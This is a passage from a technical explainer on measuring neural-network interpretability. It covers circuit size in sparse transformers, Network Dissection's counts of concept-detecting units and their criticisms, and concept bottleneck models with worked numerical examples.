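The words inside the string barely affect the head's output, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the quote detector is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other positions, and the head multiplies it by 5. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to this product, which is e⁵ ≈ 148 for the opening mark and 1 for each other position, so the opening mark gets 94% of the attention. If the quote type is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs +0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single mark.

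The multiplier, called the query, is almost constant in the real model too. Replacing it with a fixed value throughout the training data raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as removing it did. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges, including the 9 in the circuit. The other 32 could serve other purposes, but a person could check all 41.

### Predicting a failure on long lists

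A second task is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat or two if it is nested inside another list. One channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over the text so far. A second head makes the model output two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

This method should fail on long lists, because the average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.10, and a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.20, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens averages 0.05, so the model should wrongly treat it as flat.

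Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the unpruned model, which did fail on long nested lists. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These results are better evidence of understanding than the pruned circuit's loss, because the researchers predicted how the whole model would behave on unfamiliar inputs.

Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists. They may use the same method as the sparse model, or long lists may be hard for small models in general. General difficulty is less likely to explain the sparse model's errors, because they closely followed the value of the channel that holds the average.

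The bracket circuit also shows how edge counts can mislead. Its simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, fewer than the string-closing circuit. But its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without examples of the task, but they are optimistic about doing so for the string-closing circuit.

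### Can people interpret single weights?

A small circuit describes what its weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested single weights on text like the models' training data. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. For example, one weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

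Two checks determine whether a rule is right. Let L be the model's normal loss, L₀ its loss with the weight off everywhere, L₁ its loss with the weight on only where the rule applies, and L₂ its loss with the weight on only where the rule doesn't apply. Then

recovery = 1 − (L₁ − L) / (L₀ − L)

inverse = 1 − (L₂ − L) / (L₀ − L)

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose switching the weight off everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004. Keeping it on only where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.00004, so recovery is 0.90. Keeping it on only where the rule doesn't apply cuts the increase to 0.00034, so the inverse is 0.15. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.85. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

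A rule that applied everywhere would get a perfect score without saying anything about the weight, so rules may cover at most half of all positions. A random rule covering half of them would score about 0.5. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then rescored each weight's best rule on new text. For the strictest test, they required a high average over ten new samples and a result clearly better than noise. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

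| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. They differ by less than twofold on the original text and by more than sixfold on the strictest test. Using other language models to write the rules changed the shares by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models, so the order is more reliable than any single percentage.

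Most nonzero weights failed the strictest test even in the sparse models. Some may have clear roles that short rules about nearby tokens can't express. One weight involved in closing strings scored −0.98 when the rules covered only the current token and 0.83 when they extended back eight tokens. The test also identifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

Dense models might still have parts that people can understand, despite their near-zero shares. A dense network spreads its computation over many weights, so removing one usually has a tiny effect that is hard to measure. Groups of weights might have clear roles, just as combinations of units can.

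### The choice of tasks

Twenty hand-written tasks are a small sample of what a language model does. Each has an obvious rule and only two answers, so the average circuit size may reveal little about how a model writes a long program. The ranking of two models could also reverse if the researchers added tasks that suit one of them. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for close study because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each circuit. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, acknowledges that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted.

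### How pruning and ablation change the size

The choice of parts to count can matter more than the choice of model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Counting individual neurons instead of the combined outputs of each MLP layer made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for choosing neurons, about 200 were enough for an almost perfect result. This doesn't refute the 16-fold difference found by Gao and colleagues, who count neurons and measure both kinds of model in the same way. But a better pruning method could shrink dense circuits more than sparse ones and narrow that difference.

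The choice of ablation also affects what a circuit has to do. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly minor changes in ablation often led to very different faithfulness scores for the same circuit. Mean-ablation removes only information that varies across the texts used for the average. If all of those texts are lists, for example, the frozen nodes still carry the information that the current text is a list, so the circuit doesn't need a part that detects this. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over general Python code.

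They also rejected activation patching, which replaces a node's activation with its activation on a similar text. In the set-or-string task, the two texts in each pair use the same variable name. Patching would therefore leave the name in place, so the circuit would seem to work even without the part that copies the name.

Drori found that setting nodes to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than mean-ablation, which sets them to their average activation. Matching "he" or "she" to a name took about 10 nodes with zero-ablation and roughly 100 with mean-ablation. But the smaller circuits may be less faithful. Drori also tried a nonsense task in which "is" had to follow male names and "when" had to follow female ones. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the original model had no reason to learn this rule. Apparently, pruning can create a circuit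 that the model doesn't normally use by switching off the right nodes.

Another of Drori's tasks was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. In the examples used for pruning, the two always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the pruned circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in those cases, so it must have used a different method.

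One cause seems to be layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. With most nodes off, it can amplify a weak signal until the circuit gives the right answer. Preventing this made circuits much larger, but didn't always make them more faithful. Drori used zero-ablation for these results, which makes them weaker evidence against the OpenAI study. But Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits would fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces irrelevant activations with ones from random texts instead of averages.

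Circuits of equal size can also differ in quality. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared four discovery methods on a task that requires the model to name the person receiving something. The circuits were all the same size, but their average agreement with the full model ranged from 85.6% to 98.1% across methods. Pruning still selects edges that matter for the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that each of 75 circuits outperformed 100 random ones with the same number of edges, and that removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases.

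A network may have more than one circuit that is both sufficient and necessary for a task. On the same naming task, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found two circuits in GPT-2 that were both 100% accurate. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96. Removing either one reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, so both passed the kinds of test that Gao and colleagues used. The size of the smallest circuit can still be well defined, since two circuits can be equally small. But someone who studies only one of them may miss much of how the network performs the task.

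### Small circuits that are hard to read

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". A nine-edge circuit with a neuron that responds to quotation marks, the word "import" and the digit 7 would be as small as the string-closing circuit but much harder to explain. A circuit that links 200 countries to their capitals might have thousands of edges and still be easy to understand, because every part follows the same pattern.

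Nodes can also be hard to explain when the strength of their activation matters. In the bracket circuit, for example, the channel that stores the average has to represent several levels, not just on and off. Gao and colleagues tested how well their circuits worked when each node could take only two values. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights generally did better, while models with fewer had smaller circuits. Making a network sparser can therefore leave fewer parts to study but make each one harder to describe.

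## The number of human-recognisable concepts in the units

A small circuit is still hard to understand if nobody can say what its parts respond to. Network Dissection compares the units in a layer with a long list of concepts that people have names for, and counts how many different concepts match at least one unit.

### How Network Dissection counts concepts

The 1,197 concepts come from Broden, a set of about 60,000 images that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. Each concept is a scene, object, part, material, texture or colour. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The researchers merged synonyms and dropped concepts with fewer than ten examples.

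The method then works as follows:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compute the IoU of the unit with each concept across the whole image set, by adding up the overlaps in all the images and dividing by the sum of the combined areas. Images with no labels in the concept's category don't count.
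5. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept if the IoU is above 0.04.
6. Count the different labels in the layer. Bau and colleagues call this the number of unique detectors.

Suppose the images contain 10 million pixels in total. The unit's marked region then covers 0.5% of them, or 50,000 pixels. These invented counts show how it might score on three concepts:

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Overlap with the unit | IoU |
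|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 / 110,000 = 0.18 |
| Bird | 40,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 / 86,000 = 0.05 |
| Sky | 1,500,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 / 1,525,000 = 0.02 |

The unit's label is "airplane". Its IoU for birds is also above 0.04, but each unit gets only one label, so "bird" adds to the count only if it is the best match for some other unit. If the layer also has a second airplane unit, a grass unit and a unit with no match, three of its four units match a concept, but the layer has only two unique detectors, airplane and grass.

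Half of the unit's marked region is sky, yet sky scores lowest because it covers so much of the images. Even a unit active only on sky could not score above 50,000 / 1,500,000 = 0.03, so no unit could count as a sky detector. In this example, a concept can pass the cut-off only if it covers between 0.02% and 12.5% of all pixels.

Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of matches but not the order of the networks. In their 2020 study, they changed several settings, raising the share of activations above the threshold to 1%, using 1,825 concepts, and having a computer program label the images. With these settings, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These counts are not comparable with those from 2017.

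### Checking the labels with people

The researchers tested the labels by comparing them with descriptions that people had written for an earlier study. That study, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), found that networks trained only to classify scenes develop units that respond to objects. The new test used AlexNet, an older image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained on scenes. Raters first checked the human descriptions and accepted one for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer.

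For each of these 194 units, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. They didn't know whether the phrase came from a person or from Network Dissection. They accepted 91% of the human phrases and 71% of Network Dissection's labels.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the extended version of the study, breaks these results down by type of concept. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 86% of Network Dissection's scene labels, slightly more than the 81% they accepted of scene labels written by people. But they accepted only 39% of its texture labels, compared with 96% of those written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of its labels across all types of concept. The count is therefore less reliable for early layers and for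 networks with many texture units.

The 71% figure also excludes the 62 units that had no accepted human description. Raters saw only the most active regions, so they did not judge whether a label fits a unit's moderate activations.

### Comparing networks

Among networks trained on the same images, ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to classify scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to classify objects. Bau and colleagues suggest that detecting many kinds of object helps a network recognise scenes, because a scene contains several objects.

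Dividing the count by the number of units in the layer changes the order. VGG-16 then comes first, since its last convolutional layer has 512 units and ResNet-152's has 2,048. Zhou and colleagues prefer the plain count because it better reflects the variety of concepts. But the plain count ignores the units that match no concept, and anyone who wants to understand the whole layer must deal with those too.

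Width probably explains part of ResNet-152's lead. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units added many unique detectors but barely changed the network's accuracy. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, made no significant difference.

GoogLeNet ranks only fourth by this count, although it had the highest average Machine Interpretability Score of 835 models. Both can be true because a layer with a hundred easily predicted airplane units would have a high average score but only one unique detector.

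The training task also affects the count. Some versions of AlexNet trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. A version that learned to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, since it never saw colours in its input. A low count can therefore mean that the task needs few of the listed concepts, not that the network mixes concepts within its units. The counts for these networks are less certain because raters rejected most of the texture labels.

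Three copies of AlexNet trained from different random weights had similar counts. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, lowered the count considerably, though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) later found, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, that applying drop-out to AlexNet's last convolutional layer greatly reduced the number of units that matched a concept. Dreyer and colleagues found that drop-out made the units of VGG-13 clearer. The effect of drop-out may therefore depend on the network, or on the measure, since a unit can have very similar top images without matching any concept in Broden.

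Other researchers have used the count as evidence for new training methods. In *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-34 with a penalty that makes the units in a layer less alike. They report 365 unique detectors in its last group of layers, compared with 346 in an ordinary ResNet-34, and conclude that its features are less redundant and more expressive. But they count every unit with an IoU of at least 0.04, so ten airplane units add ten to their total instead of one, as in the original method. Their result suggests that more units match a concept, but not that the network has a greater variety of concepts. The difference of 19 could also be normal variation between training runs.

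### Rotating the layer

Earlier research found that random combinations of units seemed as meaningful as single units. If so, labelling single units would have no special value. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random combinations of them.

Let f(x) be the layer's list of activations for an image x, and let g be the rest of the network, so that the output is g(f(x)). The researchers multiplied the activations by a random rotation matrix Q, which changes the axes but preserves all lengths and angles. The rest of the network then starts by undoing the rotation with Qᵀ, the transpose of Q:

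r = Qf(x)

g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) = g(f(x))

The output is therefore the same for every image. With only two units, a rotation might be

r₁ = 0.6a + 0.8b

r₂ = −0.8a + 0.6b

where a is the activation of an airplane unit and b is the activation of a grass unit. An airplane with no grass might give a = 10 and b = 0, so r₁ = 6 and r₂ = −8. Grass with no airplane might give a = 0 and b = 10, so r₁ = 8 and r₂ = 6. The first new unit responds strongly to both airplanes and grass, so it is a poor match for either. But the rotation loses no information, because the next step can recover the original activations:

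a = 0.6r₁ − 0.8r₂

b = 0.8r₁ + 0.6r₂

In AlexNet, the full rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count fell in both.

Another experiment tested whether a network could learn from a rotated layer. It kept the early layers of a scene classifier fixed and retrained the later ones from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The rotated layer was about as useful as the original for classifying scenes, although far fewer of its units matched a concept.

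Bau and colleagues favor the view that interpretability is a property of a network's internal form, not of the function it computes. If they are right, no test of outputs alone could show which of two networks is more interpretable.

The other interpretation is that the count depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Multiplying the rotated activations by Qᵀ recovers the airplane unit, so on this view the network is as interpretable as it was before the rotation.

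Whether the axes are arbitrary depends on what the network does with them. AlexNet, VGG and ResNet use the ReLU activation function, which replaces every negative activation with zero. If the rotation in the example came before a ReLU, the airplane's r₂ of −8 would become 0. Undoing the rotation would then give a = 3.6 and b = 4.8, as if the picture showed some airplane and some grass. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, show that a linear step after a ReLU can always undo a change made before it only if that change reorders the units or multiplies each by a positive number, without mixing them. The ReLU therefore gives single units a special role. Bau and colleagues could rotate the layer without changing the output only because they undid the rotation before any further processing.

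Godfrey and colleagues then repeated the rotation experiment on three networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the share of units that matched a concept fell, as it had in AlexNet. It didn't fall in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the point of measurement, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which has no activation function at that point. Before rotation, these last two networks also had far fewer matching units than the ordinary ResNet-50.

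The first interpretation therefore fits layers with a ReLU, which is applied to each unit separately. The second fits layers without one, where there is less reason to expect single units to match concepts. This makes it unfair to compare a ResNet's count with ConvNeXt's, because ConvNeXt may represent just as many concepts along axes other than its individual units.

### Labelling directions instead of units

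One solution is to search for the best directions first and then label them. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) learn directions from unlabelled images and then name them with Network Dissection. They give each concept two directions. The decoding direction is used to measure how strongly the concept is present, and the encoding direction is the direction in which the activations change when more of the concept is present.

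A small invented example shows why the two directions can differ. Suppose snow raises only the first of two units, while bright light raises both equally. The encoding direction for snow is (1, 0). An image with a snow level of 3 and a brightness of 2 gives the activations

3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (5, 2)

The snow level is the first activation minus the second, 5 − 2 = 3, so the decoding direction is (1, −1). The first unit alone would give 5, because it also responds to light.

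In real networks, the learned directions often matched concepts much better than directions from two standard methods, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation. Doumanoglou and colleagues also changed a network's activations along each encoding direction and checked whether this affected its prediction more than changes along random directions did. This tests whether the network uses a concept, while the decoding direction only detects it.

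A count of labelled directions depends less on the network's axes than a count of labelled units does, because the method can find a concept spread over several units. But researchers have to choose how many directions to learn, whereas the number of units is fixed. If they learn 500 directions for one network and 200 for another, the first may match more concepts just because it has more directions.

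### Freiesleben's criticisms

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that a unit can match a concept without representing it. A unit represents "airplane" only if it is active when airplanes are present and if removing or changing it affects how the network uses that concept in its predictions. He thinks Network Dissection provides weak evidence for both conditions.

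He first objects that the overlaps are low. Even the best example units in the 2017 study have an IoU of only about 0.30, and Bau and colleagues don't explain why a cut-off of 0.04 should be enough. Second, only a small share of ResNet's units pass this cut-off, and they match only about a quarter of the concepts in Broden. Many units also match the same concept, with up to 37 matching "airplane". Finally, a match doesn't show what a unit does in the network.

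The low overlaps partly result from the method, since even a perfect airplane unit could score only 50,000 / 80,000 = 0.63 in the example with 10 million pixels. Precise outlining is also difficult for programs built to do it, and the one that labelled images for the 2020 study had an average IoU of only 23.4% on objects. A unit with a low IoU can still be a useful sign that an object is present, as unit 150 of VGG-16 is for airplanes.

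But a unit can be a useful sign of a concept and still be a poor detector of it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. On average, buses activated these units more than other things did, but many images without buses also activated them strongly. For one of the units, none of the 60 images that activated it most showed a bus.

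They found a similar problem in AlexNet with a different measure of selectivity, which made one unit look like an excellent butterfly detector. Of the 60 images that most activated the unit, 59 showed monarch butterflies, but these were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the image set. A lower activation threshold would catch more monarchs, but at the threshold that best balanced hits and false alarms, over 99% of the images that passed showed something else.

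The 99% sounds worse than it is, because monarchs made up only about 0.2% of the images. Unit 150 has the same problem. Its balanced accuracy of 85.6% gives equal weight to images with and without airplanes. Suppose it correctly classifies 85.6% of each kind, and 2 images in 1,000 show an airplane. It would then flag about 1.7 airplanes and 144 other images, so nearly 99% of flagged images would contain no airplane. "Airplane" is a fair description of what tends to activate the unit, but someone who sees that the unit is active shouldn't conclude that an airplane is present.

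Recent work with another labelling method shows the same pattern. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tested labels for 64 units in an InceptionV3 network on new images from Google. It confirmed a label if at least 80% of the images showing the concept activated the unit, and 32 units passed. One of these, labelled "snowy mountain", was active for 95% of snowy mountains but also for 53% of other images. An earlier test confirmed only 19 units in a ResNet50V2. This doesn't show that InceptionV3 is more interpretable, because the two tests used different image collections to find the labels.

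### Do the units play the concept's role?

In his last criticism, Freiesleben calls for ablation, and he finds the 2018 results unconvincing. Zhou and colleagues switched off one unit at a time in that study. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered AlexNet's accuracy over all 365 scene classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered its accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. The largest drop in a class's accuracy from removing any one unit was 50 points, for waterfalls. Freiesleben puts the average loss for a class at about 8% and expects that removing all 37 airplane units would do little harm to ResNet's airplane detection.

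Removing groups of units has larger effects than removing single units. In the 2018 study, removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference. For VGG-16, Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy at telling it from other classes to 53.0% on average, where guessing gives 50%. When they kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Removing a single unit may therefore have little effect because other units do similar work, not because the unit is unimportant.

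These results show that a few units matter greatly to each class, but they don't quite answer Freiesleben. The researchers chose the units by how much removing them hurt the network's performance on a class, not by their concept labels. A unit labelled "snow" could matter for ski resorts because it responds to some white texture that often appears with snow. Gale and colleagues similarly note that ablation results are also consistent with units that respond to unknown features weakly correlated with an object.

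In the 2018 study, Zhou and colleagues also tested the labels more directly by training a simple classifier to predict which scene class would lose the most accuracy if a unit were removed, given only the unit's IoU with each concept. They trained it on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. It picked the right class out of 365 in 38.7% of cases, so the IoU scores carry information about what a unit does in the network.

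The best evidence comes from Bau and colleagues, who took a network trained to generate pictures of churches and removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed the same. The network filled in walls and windows that the trees had covered. The researchers chose the units by their label, and removing them had the effect expected from that label. But nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to produce trees. The result also may not carry over to classifiers.

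The count does not include this evidence, so a tree unit counts the same whether removing it makes trees disappear or changes nothing.

### Concepts missing from the list

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden doesn't include. Network Dissection may then give the unit no label, or a label for something that looks similar. For example, it labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

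The list can also favor some networks over others. Much of Broden comes from a collection of labelled scenes, which may help networks trained on scenes. A network trained on ImageNet has to distinguish many breeds of dog and may have a separate unit for each. If the list contains only "dog", all those units count as one unique detector. This difference in detail could explain some of the lead that scene networks have over object networks.

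Newer methods make it easier to change the list of concepts. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies one of them, CLIP-Dissect, to vision transformers. CLIP-Dissect needs only a list of words and a set of unlabelled images. CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, scores how well each word fits each image. The method then compares these scores with a unit's activations on the same images and labels the unit with the word whose scores match best. Researchers don't have to outline objects in the images, so they can add thousands of words without any extra labelling.

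A longer list doesn't guarantee correct labels, because the best-fitting word may still fit badly. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025), which labels the units of a model trained on an infant's experience, warns that this kind of labelling can produce spurious concepts. Researchers therefore need a cut-off here too. Dreyer and colleagues subtract a unit's score for a blank description from its score for each label, and discard labels whose remaining score is below 0.025. They also group labels into broader categories, so that a unit labelled "horn" also counts under "head" and "body parts". By this method, VGG-16 has more high-level concepts than the smaller VGG-13.

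*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) finds concepts for units without a fixed list of candidates. A language model proposes a concept for a unit, an image generator produces pictures of it, and the network's response to those pictures guides the next proposal. On average, 25% of the concepts found this way were not in predefined lists.

An open vocabulary solves the problem of missing words but makes concepts harder to count. If the language model labels one unit "sofa" and another "couch", someone has to decide whether the layer has one concept or two. The same goes for "dog" and "terrier". Broden's list of concepts is fixed in advance and draws the same distinctions for every network, so it is still better for comparing counts, even though it misses some concepts.

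## The number of human-recognisable concepts a prediction uses

A network can represent a concept without using it. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and its activations also reveal which scanner took each picture. The classifier represents the scanner, but it uses this information only if changing the information would change a diagnosis. To count only the concepts a prediction uses, researchers have to trace the output back to the concepts that affected it.

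### Represented and used concepts

Researchers often look for a concept by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from a network's activations. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the network does not use the concept. They cite experiments in which probes recovered information with high accuracy from randomised representations of text.

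Methods that extract concepts automatically can go wrong in a similar way. Many of them approximate a network's activations as a weighted sum of a few patterns and treat each pattern as a concept. The approximation can be good and still lose what matters for the prediction. Suppose an invented network computes

rabbit score = 0.1 × head + 5 × fur

and one picture has a head activation of 10 and a fur activation of 1. The score is 1 + 5 = 6. A method that keeps only the head pattern preserves 99% of the sum of squared activations, but the score falls to 1.

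In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found this problem in a real network. They took pictures that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced its activations with approximations from CRAFT, an earlier extraction method. The network then classified only 40% of the train pictures correctly. Their own method, also called FACE, penalises changes to the network's predictions and kept accuracy at 100% for every class. For rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked the fur on the body first.

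Another solution is to make the network compute its output from the concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) puts a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier, so later layers receive only what the autoencoder reconstructs from its concepts. The concepts' contributions then add up exactly to the logit. In one picture of a school bus, for example, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

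The prediction certainly uses these concepts, but they have no names. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that an existing set of human labels for object parts had no label for a ship's mast, and none specific enough for the blaze on a dog's face. A count based on these labels would have the same kind of gaps as one based on Broden.

### More concepts or fewer?

Network Dissection treats a higher concept count as better, because people can name more of what a network detects when its units match more concepts. For a single prediction, a lower count usually seems better. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised a smaller share of an explanation's concepts when the explanation contained more of them.

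Suppose network A has 1,000 named concepts and uses 10 in a typical prediction, while network B has 20 and uses 4. A's vocabulary covers more, but B has shorter explanations and a vocabulary that is easier to learn. Neither vocabulary size nor the number of concepts used per prediction determines which network is more interpretable.

A low count per prediction can also mean that the named concepts explain very little. Four concepts that account for 95% of a logit are better than ten that account for the same share, but four that account for only 20% are worse than those ten. A lower count is therefore clearly better only when the share of the prediction explained is the same.

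Bhusal and colleagues measure simplicity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all concepts are equally important and approaches 1 when one dominates. Importance scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an index of 0.45. The index measures how concentrated the importance is, not how many concepts there are, so an explanation with four equally important concepts and one with 400 both score 0, although the second is far longer.

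### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has a layer of named concepts that every prediction must pass through. It classifies a picture in three steps:

1. A network called the backbone turns the picture into a list of numbers, z.
2. The concept layer computes a score for each concept, g = W_c z, where W_c is a table of learned weights.
3. The final layer computes a score for each class, W_F g + b, where W_F holds one weight for each pair of class and concept, and b holds a constant for each class.

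A concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight, as in the earlier ski-resort model.

Training the concept layer requires labels for the concepts as well as the classes. The first models with this name, from 2020, used labels from people, which are expensive to collect. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) automated the labelling in *VLG-CBM*. A language model lists visible features of each class, and an object detector searches for them in the training pictures. The method then drops any feature the detector never finds. This removes unsuitable concepts such as "loud music", which an earlier automated method included.

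Srivastava, Yan and Weng also introduced the number of effective concepts, or NEC, which is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class:

NEC = (number of nonzero weights in W_F) / (number of classes)

Here is an invented final layer with three classes and five concepts:

| | Snow | Chairlift | Runway | Airplane | Grass | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski resort | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
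| Airfield | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Pasture | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 4 |

The table has nine nonzero weights, so the NEC is 9/3 = 3. The model has five concepts, but a class depends on only three of them on average.

The NEC is easy to compute but only roughly indicates how long an explanation is. It counts a weight of 0.001 the same as a weight of 4. Explaining why the model chose "ski resort" over "pasture" involves the weights of both classes, which together use four concepts. The NEC would also be the same if every concept in the table had the wrong name.

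### Using few concepts or only showing a few

A model can use hundreds of concepts while its explanations list only the top five. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether such lists are complete for models that classify birds by species. For each species, they kept the five concepts with the largest weights, removed the rest and counted how many predictions changed.

Predictions changed in 49% of cases for LF-CBM, 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV, three earlier methods with no limit on the NEC. Their short lists therefore left out much of what determined the output. For VLG-CBM, only 0.12% of predictions changed, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had trained this version to have an NEC of 5, which left almost nothing to remove.

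### Concept leakage

Leakage occurs when a variable labelled with one concept also carries other information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. The figure for the variable's contribution to the output may be exact, but the label "sports" describes only part of the information behind it.

Small differences in a concept's score are enough for leakage. Suppose a bottleneck model gives snow a score of 0.90 in every picture of a ski resort and 0.95 in every picture of a glacier. All of the pictures contain snow, so the label "snow" doesn't explain the difference in scores. The final layer can still use that difference to tell the two classes apart, but someone reading the explanation would see only that the model used "snow".

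Random concepts give a simple demonstration. Suppose the backbone outputs two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the best classifier for some class computes 2z₁ − z₂. Replace the concept layer with two arbitrary combinations and name them after things that have nothing to do with the class:

banana = z₁ + 2z₂

trombone = 3z₁ + z₂

The final layer can then compute trombone − banana = 2z₁ − z₂, which is the best classifier. The model's high accuracy shows that the two variables carry other information, because it could do no better than guess if they carried only information about bananas and trombones.

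Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let d be the number of values the backbone outputs, k the number of random concepts, and w the weights of the classifier that the model is trying to copy. The expected squared error of the best copy is at most

λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

where λ is the largest variance of the backbone's output in any direction and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The limit falls steadily as the number of concepts grows. Once there are as many random concepts as backbone values, the model loses nothing by passing through the bottleneck.

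High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a bottleneck model relies on the concepts it names. Srivastava and colleagues recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, where random concepts do worse. These are the accuracies they report with CLIP as the backbone:

| | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | CUB (200 bird species) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 67.6% | 18.0% | 25.4% |
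| LM4CV | 53.7% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 24.3% | 42.0% |
| LF-CBM | 84.1% | 52.9% | 31.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 59.7% | 60.4% |

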